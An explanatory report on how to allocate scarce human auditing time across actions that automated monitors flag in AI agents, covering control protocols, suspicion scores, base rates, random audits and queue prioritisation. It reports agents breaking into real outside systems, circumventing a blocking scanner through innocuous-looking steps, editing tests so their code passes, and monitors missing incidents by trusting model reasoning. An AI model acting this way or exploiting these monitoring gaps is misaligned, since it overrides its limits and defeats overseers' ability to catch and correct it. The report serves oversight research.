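# Allocating scarce expert auditing time across flagged AI actions

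## What auditing a flagged AI action takes, and why time runs short

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It runs commands, edits files, queries databases and calls other programs, often for hours without supervision. Companies that run many agents cannot have people read everything the agents do, so they use an automated monitor, usually another AI model, to read the actions and mark those that look dangerous. This report calls the monitor a *watchdog*, and each warning that an action or run of actions may be dangerous a *flag*.

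Resolving a flag requires someone to examine what the agent did and reach a verdict that can change what happens next. This examination is an *audit*. The *audit budget* is the number of reviewer hours available in a period, or the number of audits that can be done in those hours. Watchdogs and audits are both parts of a *control protocol*, a set of rules for monitoring, auditing and blocking an AI's actions, meant to limit harm even if the AI is untrustworthy. Because the protocol must allow for an untrustworthy AI, a reviewer cannot simply accept the agent's account of what it was doing, and checking that account is slow.

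*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (logs of agent sessions) a week. Other AI models filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts, or one in 2,000.

### From the action to the verdict

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had found a way to reach an outside chatbot. According to the timeline that Pistillo and colleagues quote, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Almost nine-tenths of the delay therefore came after the review began. Pistillo and colleagues split such delays into the lags from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. The agent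 keeps working through all three unless the protocol pauses it.

The reviewer receives a packet of evidence. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether tool-using agents refuse at the right moments, provides a good example. Its packet contains the user's objective, the policy rule at stake, and the disputed part of the run: the request, the agent's reply, its tool calls and their results. It also shows the relevant state of the environment before and after, with the differences between the two. Finally, it includes the result of an automated rule-based check, the labels and confidence scores of two AI judges, and a summary of why the judges disagree.

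In this benchmark, a person audits a run only when the automated checks fail to settle it. The judges may disagree or be unsure, the rule-based check may show what happened but not whether it was justified, or the evidence may support more than one reading. The automated checks have already settled the easy cases, which is one reason to expect human audits to take longer than a typical flag would suggest.

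The packet often leaves out the fact that matters most. In its 2026 alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during supposedly closed exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. A log of such a run shows the commands, but not whether the target belonged to the exercise, whether anyone had authorised the attack, or whether the model had good reason to know that the system was real. Investigators had to reconstruct these facts by reading the model's written reasoning, asking it follow-up questions, analysing its internal activations, and rerunning it from chosen points in the log with the evidence edited to see whether it would act differently.

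In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After the longer study, it revised that view, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. A reviewer with only fifteen minutes and the written reasoning would very likely have stopped at the July conclusion. Anthropic's new offline monitors also missed the most serious incident when tested on it, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

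If the reviewer finds a false alarm, the agent carries on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the session and resumes it if the monitor was wrong. If the flag is right, stopping the run may be only a small part of the work. Anthropic notified the outside parties whose systems its models had entered. OpenAI suspended internal access to an entire model and built new tests from the failures before restoring it. Real but minor violations call for a repair and perhaps a note to whoever maintains the monitor. Cases the reviewer cannot decide go to someone who knows the field.

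These verdicts have to come quickly. Pistillo and colleagues report that staff are expected to either recognise a false alarm promptly or pause the agent within 30 minutes, though they add that a fair share of cases takes substantially longer. Wrongly pausing an agent is also easier to notice than wrongly dismissing a flag, because the paused agent's owner will complain. After a wrong dismissal, the dangerous agent keeps running, with a record that a person checked it.

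### Single actions and whole runs

A reviewer can sometimes judge a flagged action on its own, but sometimes needs to see the steps around it. Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions or asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI found that this breaks down for agents that work for hours or days. In one case, a scanner blocked an agent's attempt to get at private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. The agent then worked around the scanner through steps that could each look acceptable, and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. A reviewer who saw only one of those steps might well have cleared it. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of actions in a run.

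Whole runs are long. Those in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. Reading a run properly is a different task from checking a command, and having more material does not guarantee a good verdict. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), auditors had the full record of a research project, AI assistance and 90 minutes of active work, but their verdicts on whether the project was honest were not significantly better than chance. This was a harsh test because a human expert had set out to deceive them, but a control protocol has to allow for an agent that also tries to deceive its auditors.

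Changing the unit of review also changes the number of items, which can be misleading. Bundling a hundred actions into one run turns a hundred items into one, but the reviewer still has to get through all the actions and now has to see how they connect. Bundling saves time when actions share context. Ten flags from one session probably take much less time to review than ten flags from ten sessions, because the reviewer has to work out only once what the agent's task was and what it was allowed to touch.

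### The throughput condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a study of human review in places like patent offices and courts, writes the basic constraint as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one item takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Put in words, items times time per item must not exceed reviewer time. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. As bookkeeping it is hard to dispute, and the uncertainty sits in L, since somebody has to decide what depth is required.

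Published figures for L vary enormously:

- In *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, human auditors checked samples already broken down into separate claims and took a median of 88 seconds each.
- *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 24 to 36 minutes for one customer-service conversation with a voice agent, or 10 to 15 cases in a six-hour day. Longer and more error-ridden conversations took more.
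- The research audits by Shenoy and colleagues used 90 minutes, about sixty times the *AgentHop* median, and that was not enough.
- METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

None of these is a measurement of routine flag review, but they give a sense of the range. Naito divides the time per item into working out what kind of statement it is, judging it, and acting on the judgement. For a flagged action, acting on the judgement can mean stopping jobs, revoking access and writing to outsiders, and a more accurate watchdog doesn't shorten that work.

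When the condition fails, reviewers have to give up some depth, coverage or speed. They lose depth when they keep opening every item but spend less time on each. Naito cites evidence from patent examination, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. Patent examination is only loosely comparable to reviewing flags, but the direction of the effect is worrying because the easy way to finish a flag early is to dismiss it.

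When time is short, reviewers who keep their standards leave some items unopened. Something similar happened in Anthropic's own investigation. Its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, relied on a search by AI agents because the volume was large and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts, and an incident from January 2026 came to light only in August. Anthropic then expanded the scan to about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Claude did that review, which would have taken people 2.3 million hours at 15 minutes per transcript.

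If reviewers examine every flag thoroughly, they fall behind. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can review 50 a week, a backlog of 100 weeks. They concede that reviewers could probably go faster in an emergency. But some of that speed would presumably come from less thorough reviews, and tired reviewers have less capacity than headcount alone would imply.

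Hiring more reviewers delays the overrun, but not for long. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years on Naito's formula. Naito is writing about institutions that cannot control how much people submit. A company does control how many agents it runs, so it could in principle slow them to the pace of its reviewers. But it has an incentive to do the opposite. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's observation that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and a company that sees such a figure will want less waiting.

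### A running example

It helps to have one set of numbers to carry through the rest of the argument. These are invented, and chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Invented quantity | Per week |
|---|---|
| Actions taken by agents | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 5 |
| Dangerous actions flagged (80% catch rate) | 4 |
| Harmless actions flagged (0.1% false alarm rate) | about 1,000 |
| Total flags | about 1,004 |
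| Four generalists, 30 hours each, 15 minutes a flag | 480 audits |
| One cybersecurity specialist, 40 hours, 2 hours a case | 20 cases |
| One biologist, 20 hours, 2 hours a case | 10 cases |

The *catch rate* is the share of dangerous actions that the watchdog flags, here four out of five. Auditing flags cannot find the fifth, because it was never flagged. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that the watchdog flags. *Precision*, which is easy to confuse with the catch rate, is the share of flags that are right. Here it is only 4 out of 1,004, or about 0.4%, because dangerous actions are so rare.

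A *generalist* is a trained reviewer without deep knowledge of the field that a flag concerns. A *specialist*, such as a virologist or an intrusion analyst, has professional knowledge of that field. The 15 minutes allowed for a generalist's review is a guess between the 88 seconds and the half-hour above. The example's flag rate is close to that of Anthropic's monitors, which flag one to two transcripts in every thousand, although their rate is for whole transcripts and the example's is for single actions. The example's staffing is generous. At 15 minutes each, Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags would occupy more than 800 people reviewing for 30 hours a week.

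Even so, the example fails the throughput condition. The week's flags need 251 hours of generalist time, and the four generalists have 120. They could spend about seven minutes on every flag. They could keep to 15 minutes and leave 524 flags unopened, in which case, if they picked at random, they would expect to open about two of the four dangerous ones. Or they could save the unopened flags for later, and the queue would grow by 524 a week. Nine generalists could review every flag, provided that a generalist can judge each one in 15 minutes. The specialists cannot make up the difference. If every flag needed a specialist, the week's flags would take about 2,000 hours, and the two specialists have 60 between them.

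## What a suspicion score tells a reviewer

The reviewers in the running example get 1,004 flags a week and have time for 480, so they need some way to choose among them. Many watchdogs supply a *suspicion score* for this and flag an action when its score passes a threshold. The score could represent where an action ranks among the others, how likely it is to be dangerous, how much harm it would do, or how confident the watchdog is in its own reasoning. These often differ, partly because the instructions that produce the scores tend to conflate them.

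### Four meanings of one number

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that judge an agent's planned steps, shows how this happens. Its prompt defines a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty that the agent has done something unacceptable and 50 means having no idea. It then suggests treating the score as the probability that the run contains something unethical. These instructions conflict. If one action in 200,000 is dangerous, a monitor with no idea about a particular action should put the probability at one in 200,000, but the scale requires it to write 50.

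*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10 and records a 5 whenever the monitor's reply contains no usable score, such as when the model refuses to answer. A reviewer who sees only a 5 can't tell moderate suspicion from a missing score. Still, the scale did significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict when false alarms had to stay rare. A score like this is useful for ranking, which only requires the order to be right.

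A *calibrated probability* must meet a harder standard. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, gives the usual definition, that predictions made with probability p are correct about p of the time. Of 100 flags with a calibrated score of 90%, about 90 should be right. Suppose a watchdog gives a score of 90 to a group of flags of which 1% are right, and a score of 50 to a group of which 0.1% are right. The order is good, because the flags with the higher score are ten times as likely to be right. But the scores are far too high as probabilities, and a reviewer who read them that way would pause many innocent agents.

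*Severity* is the harm an action would do if the flag were right. A monitor may assign a very high probability to one agent having read a configuration file without permission and a low probability to another preparing to copy out customer records, even though copying the records would do more harm. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents assigns severity levels. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the monitor read tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts at a moderate level, many of them from deliberate internal tests. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming. The level describes the kind of misbehaviour, so a reviewer still has to judge how likely it is to have happened.

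*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) distinguishes the share of approved payments that are fraudulent from the share of approved money that goes to fraud. The first can be low while the second is high if the few frauds a bank approves are large. A reviewer deciding which flagged actions to open likewise needs to know both the probability of harm and its severity, since expected harm is the product of the two.

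The watchdog's *confidence in its own reasoning* is different again. A person can be quite sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a watchdog can be sure, after a careful reading, that a run has a 3% chance of being dangerous. Language models' confidence also turns out to be a poor guide to whether they are right:

- *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined models that judged whether a passage was relevant to a search. On yes-or-no judgements, every model's average confidence was above 95% for its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones, so a reviewer could not have used it even to rank them.
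- Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that when language models judge other models' output, their confidence significantly overstates how often they are correct.
- *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the confidence that models gave to an answer when it came from themselves and when it came from a user. On one cluster of wrong answers, the models rightly gave the user's answer close to zero and gave their own up to 60%.

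None of these studies tested watchdogs on agents. But a watchdog that reasons to a verdict and then gives a score is also grading its own answer, so the same bias seems likely.

### From the base rate to precision

The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are dangerous. Even when a watchdog's error rates are known and low, the share of its flags that are correct depends largely on the base rate.

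Write b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate. Out of N actions, bN are dangerous, and the watchdog flags a share c of them, which makes bcN right flags. The other (1 − b)N actions are harmless, and the watchdog flags a share f of those, which makes (1 − b)fN wrong flags. Dividing the right flags by all the flags cancels N and leaves

precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

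This is Bayes' rule applied to flags. In the running example, b is 5 in a million, c is 0.8 and f is 0.001. The top of the fraction is 0.000004 and the bottom is about 0.001004, so precision is about 0.4%, the same 4 in 1,004 as before.

A flag from the watchdog is strong evidence of danger, even though about 250 harmless actions are flagged for every dangerous one. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by c/f, where c is the share of dangerous actions the watchdog flags and f is the share of harmless ones it flags. Here c/f is 800, so a flag raises the odds from about 1 to 200,000 to about 1 to 250.

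Catching all five dangerous actions would raise the watchdog's precision only to 0.5%, while cutting its false alarm rate by a factor of ten would raise it to nearly 4%. For half its flags to be right, the watchdog could raise only about four false alarms per million harmless actions.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought this argument to computer security. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, the rate in the running example, about 2% would be right. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an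 intrusion detector, and expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all of them. He based that expectation on studies of plants such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested it in computer security.

A watchdog that is well calibrated in testing can also be miscalibrated in real work, because the base rate is different. Suppose developers calibrate it on a test set in which half the runs are dangerous. The odds of danger start out even, so a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, means that the evidence in the run multiplies the odds by 9. In the running example, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 22,000, yet the watchdog still reports 90%. Its scores still rank the runs in the same order, but they overstate the probability of danger.

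Published error rates usually come without a base rate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which classifiers approve or block actions in place of the user. They are meant to stop overeager actions, and one of Anthropic's examples is deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the full system wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly stopped 8.5% of the 10,000. A block multiplies the odds that an action is overeager by c/f, which is 11 for the first stage and about 200 for the full system.

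These figures don't show what share of blocks are correct, because that depends on how common overeager actions are. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, about 17% of the full system's blocks are correct, but the share falls to about 0.2% if only one in 100,000 is.

High precision can mislead too. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary that deserves some caution, describes a test of auto mode on 253 actions from tasks that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier blocked 27 of the 142 unauthorised actions and 22 of the 111 authorised ones, so 27 of its 49 blocks (55%) were right. That is far higher than 0.4%, but no better than a reviewer would have done by picking actions at random, because 56% of all the actions in the test were unauthorised.

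### Why context settles cases that the score cannot

Security analysts, who have worked with automated alarms for decades, often do not share the assumption made so far that a harmless flag is the watchdog's mistake. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate from an interview. In the survey, one respondent found a real threat in only 1 of every 100 alerts, but another judged 50 of every 200 to be legitimate.

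Most of the alarms the analysts called "false positives" were *benign triggers*, which correctly matched a suspicious pattern but had a legitimate explanation. One customer sold folding drop tables, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts could not switch the alarm off because a real attack would match it too.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues later measured this using 115 million network alerts from one supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, while 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% were failed attacks. The failed attacks show that a high probability of an attack does not imply high severity, because the alerts were right and no damage followed. The centre runs an unusually open network, so the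 proportions may differ on a company's network.

For AI agents, the closest evidence comes from Snowflake, a data company that sells the detector it was testing. Snowflake reviewed 610 of its own internal agent sessions that the detector had flagged:

| Outcome of review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detections | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detections | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
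| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision is therefore at least 3.4%, and at most 8% if every undecided session turned out to be bad. The low figure is fairly believable because Snowflake, as the seller, has reasons to prefer a higher one, although it also wrote and applied the review rubric. The company says that these are not production accuracy figures. The sample came from the detector, the rubric was conservative and 26 cases remained open. The detector is also mainly meant to catch people misusing agents, a narrower target than agents that misbehave by themselves.

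Most of the 561 authorised sessions were tasks such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, which involve actions that look like attacks. An engineer who asks an agent to probe a server for weaknesses produces much the same record whether or not anyone approved the work. A watchdog that reads only the record, however capable, has to give approved and unapproved sessions about the same score. If 3% of the sessions that look like this are unauthorised, the best score it can give each one is 3%. A reviewer who looks up the approval can move that estimate close to zero or close to certainty.

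Snowflake found that the detector's confidence and the technique it identified were poor substitutes for this kind of context. The company now plans to put ownership, authorisation, requested scope and actual effect at the top of the evidence before a case goes further. If that works, it would probably save reviewers more time than improving the score would.

Having the context available is not quite enough, however. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 working analysts six cases built from real alarms at their own centre. One case was a port scan that was worth pursuing unless the analyst knew that the scanning machine was the company's own vulnerability scanner, which made it trivial to dismiss. The analysts' verdicts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the real cause. Some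 complained of missing information even though they had all the necessary tools. Their self-confidence did not track the accuracy of their explanations either, so reviewers' certainty should be treated with some of the same suspicion as a watchdog's.

### Measuring what the watchdog misses

A team that audits only flags can measure precision by counting how many of the audited flags were right, but it cannot measure the catch rate. In the running example, the reviewers could audit every flag for a year without learning that the watchdog misses one dangerous action in five.

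The choice of which cases to examine also determines which outcomes anyone learns, which is known as the *selective-labels problem*. The problem can compound if a company retrains its monitor only on audited flags, because the monitor may get better at catching the attacks it already detects without improving on the others.

In fraud work the outcomes also arrive late, through disputes and investigations. Deng proves that past records alone cannot solve this. For any set of payments that a bank currently approves automatically and whose outcomes have not yet arrived, everything the bank has observed so far would be the same whether all of them were honest or all were fraudulent. No calculation on the observed data can therefore distinguish the two cases. The bank needs an assumption about how quickly fraud changes, and it needs audits selected at random.

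Developers can look for misses with less effort by running the watchdog on actions they already know to be dangerous, but the miss rate then depends on which actions they test. Auto mode missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 real cases and 81% of the deliberately ambiguous cases that BestHub describes. With only 52 cases, the 17% is also imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 9% and 30%.

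A company can also compare flags with incidents that came to light some other way. OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction its employees had separately reported, according to IT Brief UK. This is reassuring about misbehaviour that employees notice, but subtler misbehaviour could easily escape both them and the monitor. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues found that 4 of 11 successful attacks could not be detected from the network alerts, and that count leaves out any attacks nobody discovered.

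*Random audits* close this gap in principle. The team picks unflagged actions by chance, whatever their score, and examines them as if the watchdog had flagged them. Suppose it does 300 of these and finds nothing. If a share p of unflagged actions were dangerous, the chance that all n audits came up clean would be

(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence. For small p the solution is close to 3/n, known as the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With 300 clean audits, p is below about 1%. Deng uses a more general bound that also handles audits with finds, and it reduces to the same bound for a single test with no finds at 95% confidence.

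This bound is on the share of unflagged actions that are dangerous. People loosely call it a miss rate below 1%, but it doesn't directly measure the share of dangerous actions that the watchdog misses. The running example has about 999,000 unflagged actions a week, so the bound allows for almost 10,000 dangerous ones among them, but the example has only five dangerous actions altogether. If the watchdog missed all five, 300 random audits would still find none of them 99.85% of the time, and those audits would take 75 of the team's 120 weekly hours.

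The team would need about 600,000 clean audits to lower the bound on the true share of dangerous actions to the base rate of one in 200,000, which would take 24 years at 480 audits a week. Reviewer error also raises the bound. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the dangerous actions they open, the bound after 300 clean audits is 1.25% instead of 1%.

Tax authorities have run random audits for far longer than AI companies have, and with much better results. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, in addition to its audits of suspicious returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test different methods of choosing which returns to audit. In each simulated year, a method could pick 600 of more than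 10,000 returns.

| Selection method | Unpaid tax found | Average bias in the estimate of underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| Risk-weighted random selection | $41.5 million | 0.4% |
| Purely random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Always auditing the tax returns with the highest predictions found the most money but gave a biased picture of the rest. Replacing a tenth of the picks with random ones cut the bias by a factor of more than 2.5, and the risk-weighted method did better still. It groups returns by predicted risk, draws more often from the riskier groups, and picks at random within each group. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the method can weight each result by the inverse of that chance. Its estimates are right on average but can be far off in any particular year, with a standard deviation of 31% against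 9% for the method that always took the highest predictions.

The same weighting would help with agents. Suppose 10,000 unflagged actions score just below the threshold. A team could audit 200 of those and 100 of the remaining 989,000. A miss found just below the threshold would stand for 50 actions, and one found among the rest for about 9,900. This concentrates effort where misses seem most likely, but it leaves the actions the watchdog scored as perfectly innocent almost unexamined. All of this also assumes the agent doesn't adapt to the audits.

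The larger difference between auditing tax returns and auditing AI agents is the base rate. In the tax data, 47% of randomly chosen returns led to a correction of at least $200, so 600 random audits produced around 280 finds. In the running example, 600 random audits would produce an average of 0.003 finds. The tax results are therefore a good argument for random audits of common, minor violations, such as agents reading files they shouldn't, but they give little reason to expect that random audits can measure misses that occur once in a million actions.

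Fraud is an intermediate case. Deng tested random auditing on three public data sets of financial crime, simulating the audits by revealing known outcomes. Assuming fraud patterns did not change, the method let a bank automate 67% to 84% of decisions, while people still reviewed 24% to 46% of cases. If the bank audited too few cases, it waited a long time for enough evidence to automate anything, and if it audited too many, the audits used up the reviewer time that automation was supposed to save.

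Audits also vary in cost. In Thomson Reuters' *Machine learning may improve audit efficiency study finds*, a critic named Plumley objects that the IRS study ignores this, and suggests that adding random audits might be cheaper than improving the targeted ones. Henderson agrees that cost is important, but answers that an agency that puts its budget first might stop auditing whole parts of the income range, despite the misreporting there. A company that audits AI agents faces a similar temptation to skip biology and cybersecurity. If a random audit in those fields takes two hours of a specialist's time, the 30 cases a week in the running example leave little room for it. But skipping those fields would leave the watchdog's misses unmeasured where a miss could do the most harm.

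## Which flag to review first

The generalists in the running example have time to review fewer than half of the week's flags. If the flags were perfectly ordered, they would open all four dangerous ones in that time, roughly twice as many as they would catch by picking at random.

Sorting flags by suspicion score alone ignores how much harm the flagged actions could do and how long each flag takes to check. Suppose one reviewer has three flags waiting. In A, an agent may have read a file without permission. In B, an agent may be preparing a way into a customer's network. In C, an agent may have edited a test so that its own code would pass. The numbers are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units. The probabilities are calibrated, which real scores often aren't.

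| Flag | Probability | Harm if dangerous | Review time | Expected harm | Expected harm per review hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 15 minutes | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.02 | 100 | 120 minutes | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 20 minutes | 0.50 | 1.5 |

### Sorting by score, harm and time

*Highest score first* gives the order A, C, B and needs only the watchdog's output. Some social media platforms use it to decide which posts human reviewers see first, according to Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*. Platforms have had too many flags and too few reviewers for years, so much of the useful research is about posts rather than AI actions.

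*Highest expected harm first* ranks the flags by probability times harm, which gives the order B, C, A. Flag B comes first because its expected harm is four times that of C, even though it is probably a false alarm.

*Highest expected harm per reviewer minute* also divides by the review time, which gives the order C, A, B. B drops to last because a reviewer could check six flags like C in the two hours B takes, and those six would total 3 units of expected harm.

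The per-minute order comes from queueing theory, where it is the *cμ rule*. Here c is the cost of keeping a case waiting for one minute, and μ is the number of such cases a reviewer finishes per minute, or one divided by the review time. To see why the rule works, take two neighbouring cases in a queue, i and j, with review times tᵢ and tⱼ. If the reviewer does i first, j waits an extra tᵢ minutes, at a cost of cⱼtᵢ. If the reviewer does j first, i waits an extra tⱼ minutes, at a cost of cᵢtⱼ. The other cases wait equally long either way. So i should go first when

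cᵢ / tᵢ > cⱼ / tⱼ

Swapping every pair that breaks this condition eventually sorts the whole queue.

The proof applies to harm that builds up at a steady rate while a case waits. Suppose the three agents are still running, and the expected harms in the table are amounts per hour. Reviewing the flags in the order C, A, B then leads to 5.51 units of expected harm by the time the reviewer finishes, compared with 5.53 for A, C, B and 5.94 for B, C, A. The differences are small because the reviewer gets to all three flags. Order matters much more when the reviewer never gets to some flags.

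Facebook has used a version of the per-minute rule. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a "review value" that weighs the bad experiences a review would prevent against the review's cost and effort. This value can depend on a post's predicted views, its severity and the review time. The goal is to maximize total review value within a fixed supply of reviewer time.

The paper also explains why Facebook could not simply rely on the theory. The version of the cμ rule it discusses assumes that cases arrive at a steady rate, that there are enough reviewers to keep up, and that the harm from delaying each case is known when it arrives. At Facebook, cases arrived unevenly and faster than reviewers could handle them, and nobody knew how severe a post was until someone reviewed it. A team reviewing flagged agents has all of these problems too.

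### Large cases and small budgets

Now suppose the reviewer has only 120 minutes, and any flag not reviewed today will never be reviewed. Under the per-minute rule, the reviewer audits C and then A, which takes 35 minutes and covers 0.8 units of expected harm. The remaining 85 minutes are not enough for B. Auditing only B would have taken all 120 minutes and covered 2 units.

Taking the best remaining case at each step is a *greedy* method, and it fails here because B would use the whole budget. The reviewer can fix this by comparing the greedy selection with the single most valuable case that fits and taking whichever is better. This always covers at least half as much as the best possible selection, and in this example it picks B, which is the best.

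The greedy method also never falls short of the best selection by more than the value of the first case that doesn't fit. That loss is trivial for the generalists, who have 7,200 minutes a week and spend 15 on each flag. It matters more for the cybersecurity specialist, who has 40 hours. An investigation that needs 30 of those hours would either take most of the week or never reach the top of the list.

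If the reviewer can start B in the leftover 85 minutes and finish it tomorrow, the per-minute order wastes no reviewing time, although B's agent may keep running overnight.

### When an audit would change nothing

The rules based on expected harm count all of that harm as the benefit of an audit. This is right only if the agent would carry on unless a reviewer stopped it and the reviewer would always reach the correct verdict. The *value of information* requires neither assumption. It is how much better the team expects to do by deciding after the audit than by deciding now. If every possible verdict would lead to the same decision, the value is zero, and the reviewer should skip the case however alarming it looks.

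Let p be the probability that the flag is right, h the harm if it is, and k the cost of stopping an agent that turns out to be harmless. Assume that stopping a dangerous agent prevents all of the harm. Without an audit, the team can let the agent run and expect to lose ph, or stop it and expect to lose (1 − p)k. It will choose the smaller loss. A perfect audit removes that loss, so

value of a perfect audit = the smaller of ph and (1 − p)k

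Suppose the team loses 0.5 units when it stops a harmless agent. A perfect audit is then worth 0.30 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.45 for C. The value of auditing B has fallen from 2 to 0.49 because the team can stop B without an audit and lose little.

This reverses the best plan for the 120 minutes. The team should now stop B without auditing it and review C and A, for an expected loss of 0.49. If it audited B instead, it would have to let A run and stop C without checking either, for an expected loss of 0.75. Auditing B is better only if stopping a harmless agent causes a loss of more than about 0.82 units.

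A case like B is worth reviewing only if the reviewer is accurate enough for the team to trust a clean verdict. Suppose the reviewer never accuses a harmless agent but recognises only half of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer clears B, the probability of danger falls from 2% to about 1%, which leaves about 1 unit of expected harm. The team would lose less by stopping B, so it would do so whatever the reviewer concluded, and the two hours would achieve nothing. With a reviewer who recognises 80% of dangerous cases, the audit is worth only 0.09 units.

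However, stopping agents can't generally replace auditing them. In the running example, about 0.4% of flags are right, so if stopping a harmless agent does 0.5 units of harm, stopping an average flagged agent without an audit is worthwhile only when the potential harm is above about 125 units. A company that stopped the agents behind all 524 unopened flags would interrupt more than 500 harmless jobs a week. The team also learns from audits how reliable the watchdog is, so a case this rule skips may still be worth opening as a random audit.

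Sometimes a team can get information just by waiting. Gocmen and colleagues give an example in which a text post and a video arrive in every period, and a reviewer has time for one of them. The text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. The video does 3 units in its first period and then, with equal probability, either no more harm or 6 units in each of the next four. The new video is doing more harm now (3 units against 2) and has a higher expected total (15 against 10), so a reviewer following either of the usual rules would choose it every time.

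But half of those videos would have stopped doing harm by themselves. The reviewer does better by waiting one period, reviewing the video if it has taken off, and otherwise reviewing the new text post. On these numbers, each review then prevents 17 units of harm on average instead of 15.

Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a method that assigns a value to reviewer time and counts a post's future harm only up to that value, since a reviewer can step in later if the harm grows. They simulated it using real viewing histories of YouTube videos and made-up probabilities that each video violated policy. The method needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews than the existing rules to prevent the same number of harmful views.

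Waiting before review could also work for some flagged agents. An hour after an agent opens an unusual configuration file, it may have finished a routine task or begun copying out data, and either would make the case much easier to judge. But waiting can be riskier with an agent, which can delete a database in one step, than with a post, whose harm builds up as more people view it.

### Deadlines and harm that nobody can undo

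An audit can only prevent harm that hasn't happened by the time someone acts on the verdict. The h in the calculations above should therefore be the harm if nobody audits the case minus the harm if the audit finishes when the reviewer would actually finish it.

Queueing theory has a version of the cμ rule for cases that eventually stop doing harm on their own. The *cμ/θ rule* divides cμ by θ, the rate at which waiting cases drop out of the queue without review. The ratio c/θ is the harm a case is still expected to do if nobody reviews it. Even a very harmful post that millions of people saw yesterday gets a low priority if nobody will see it again.

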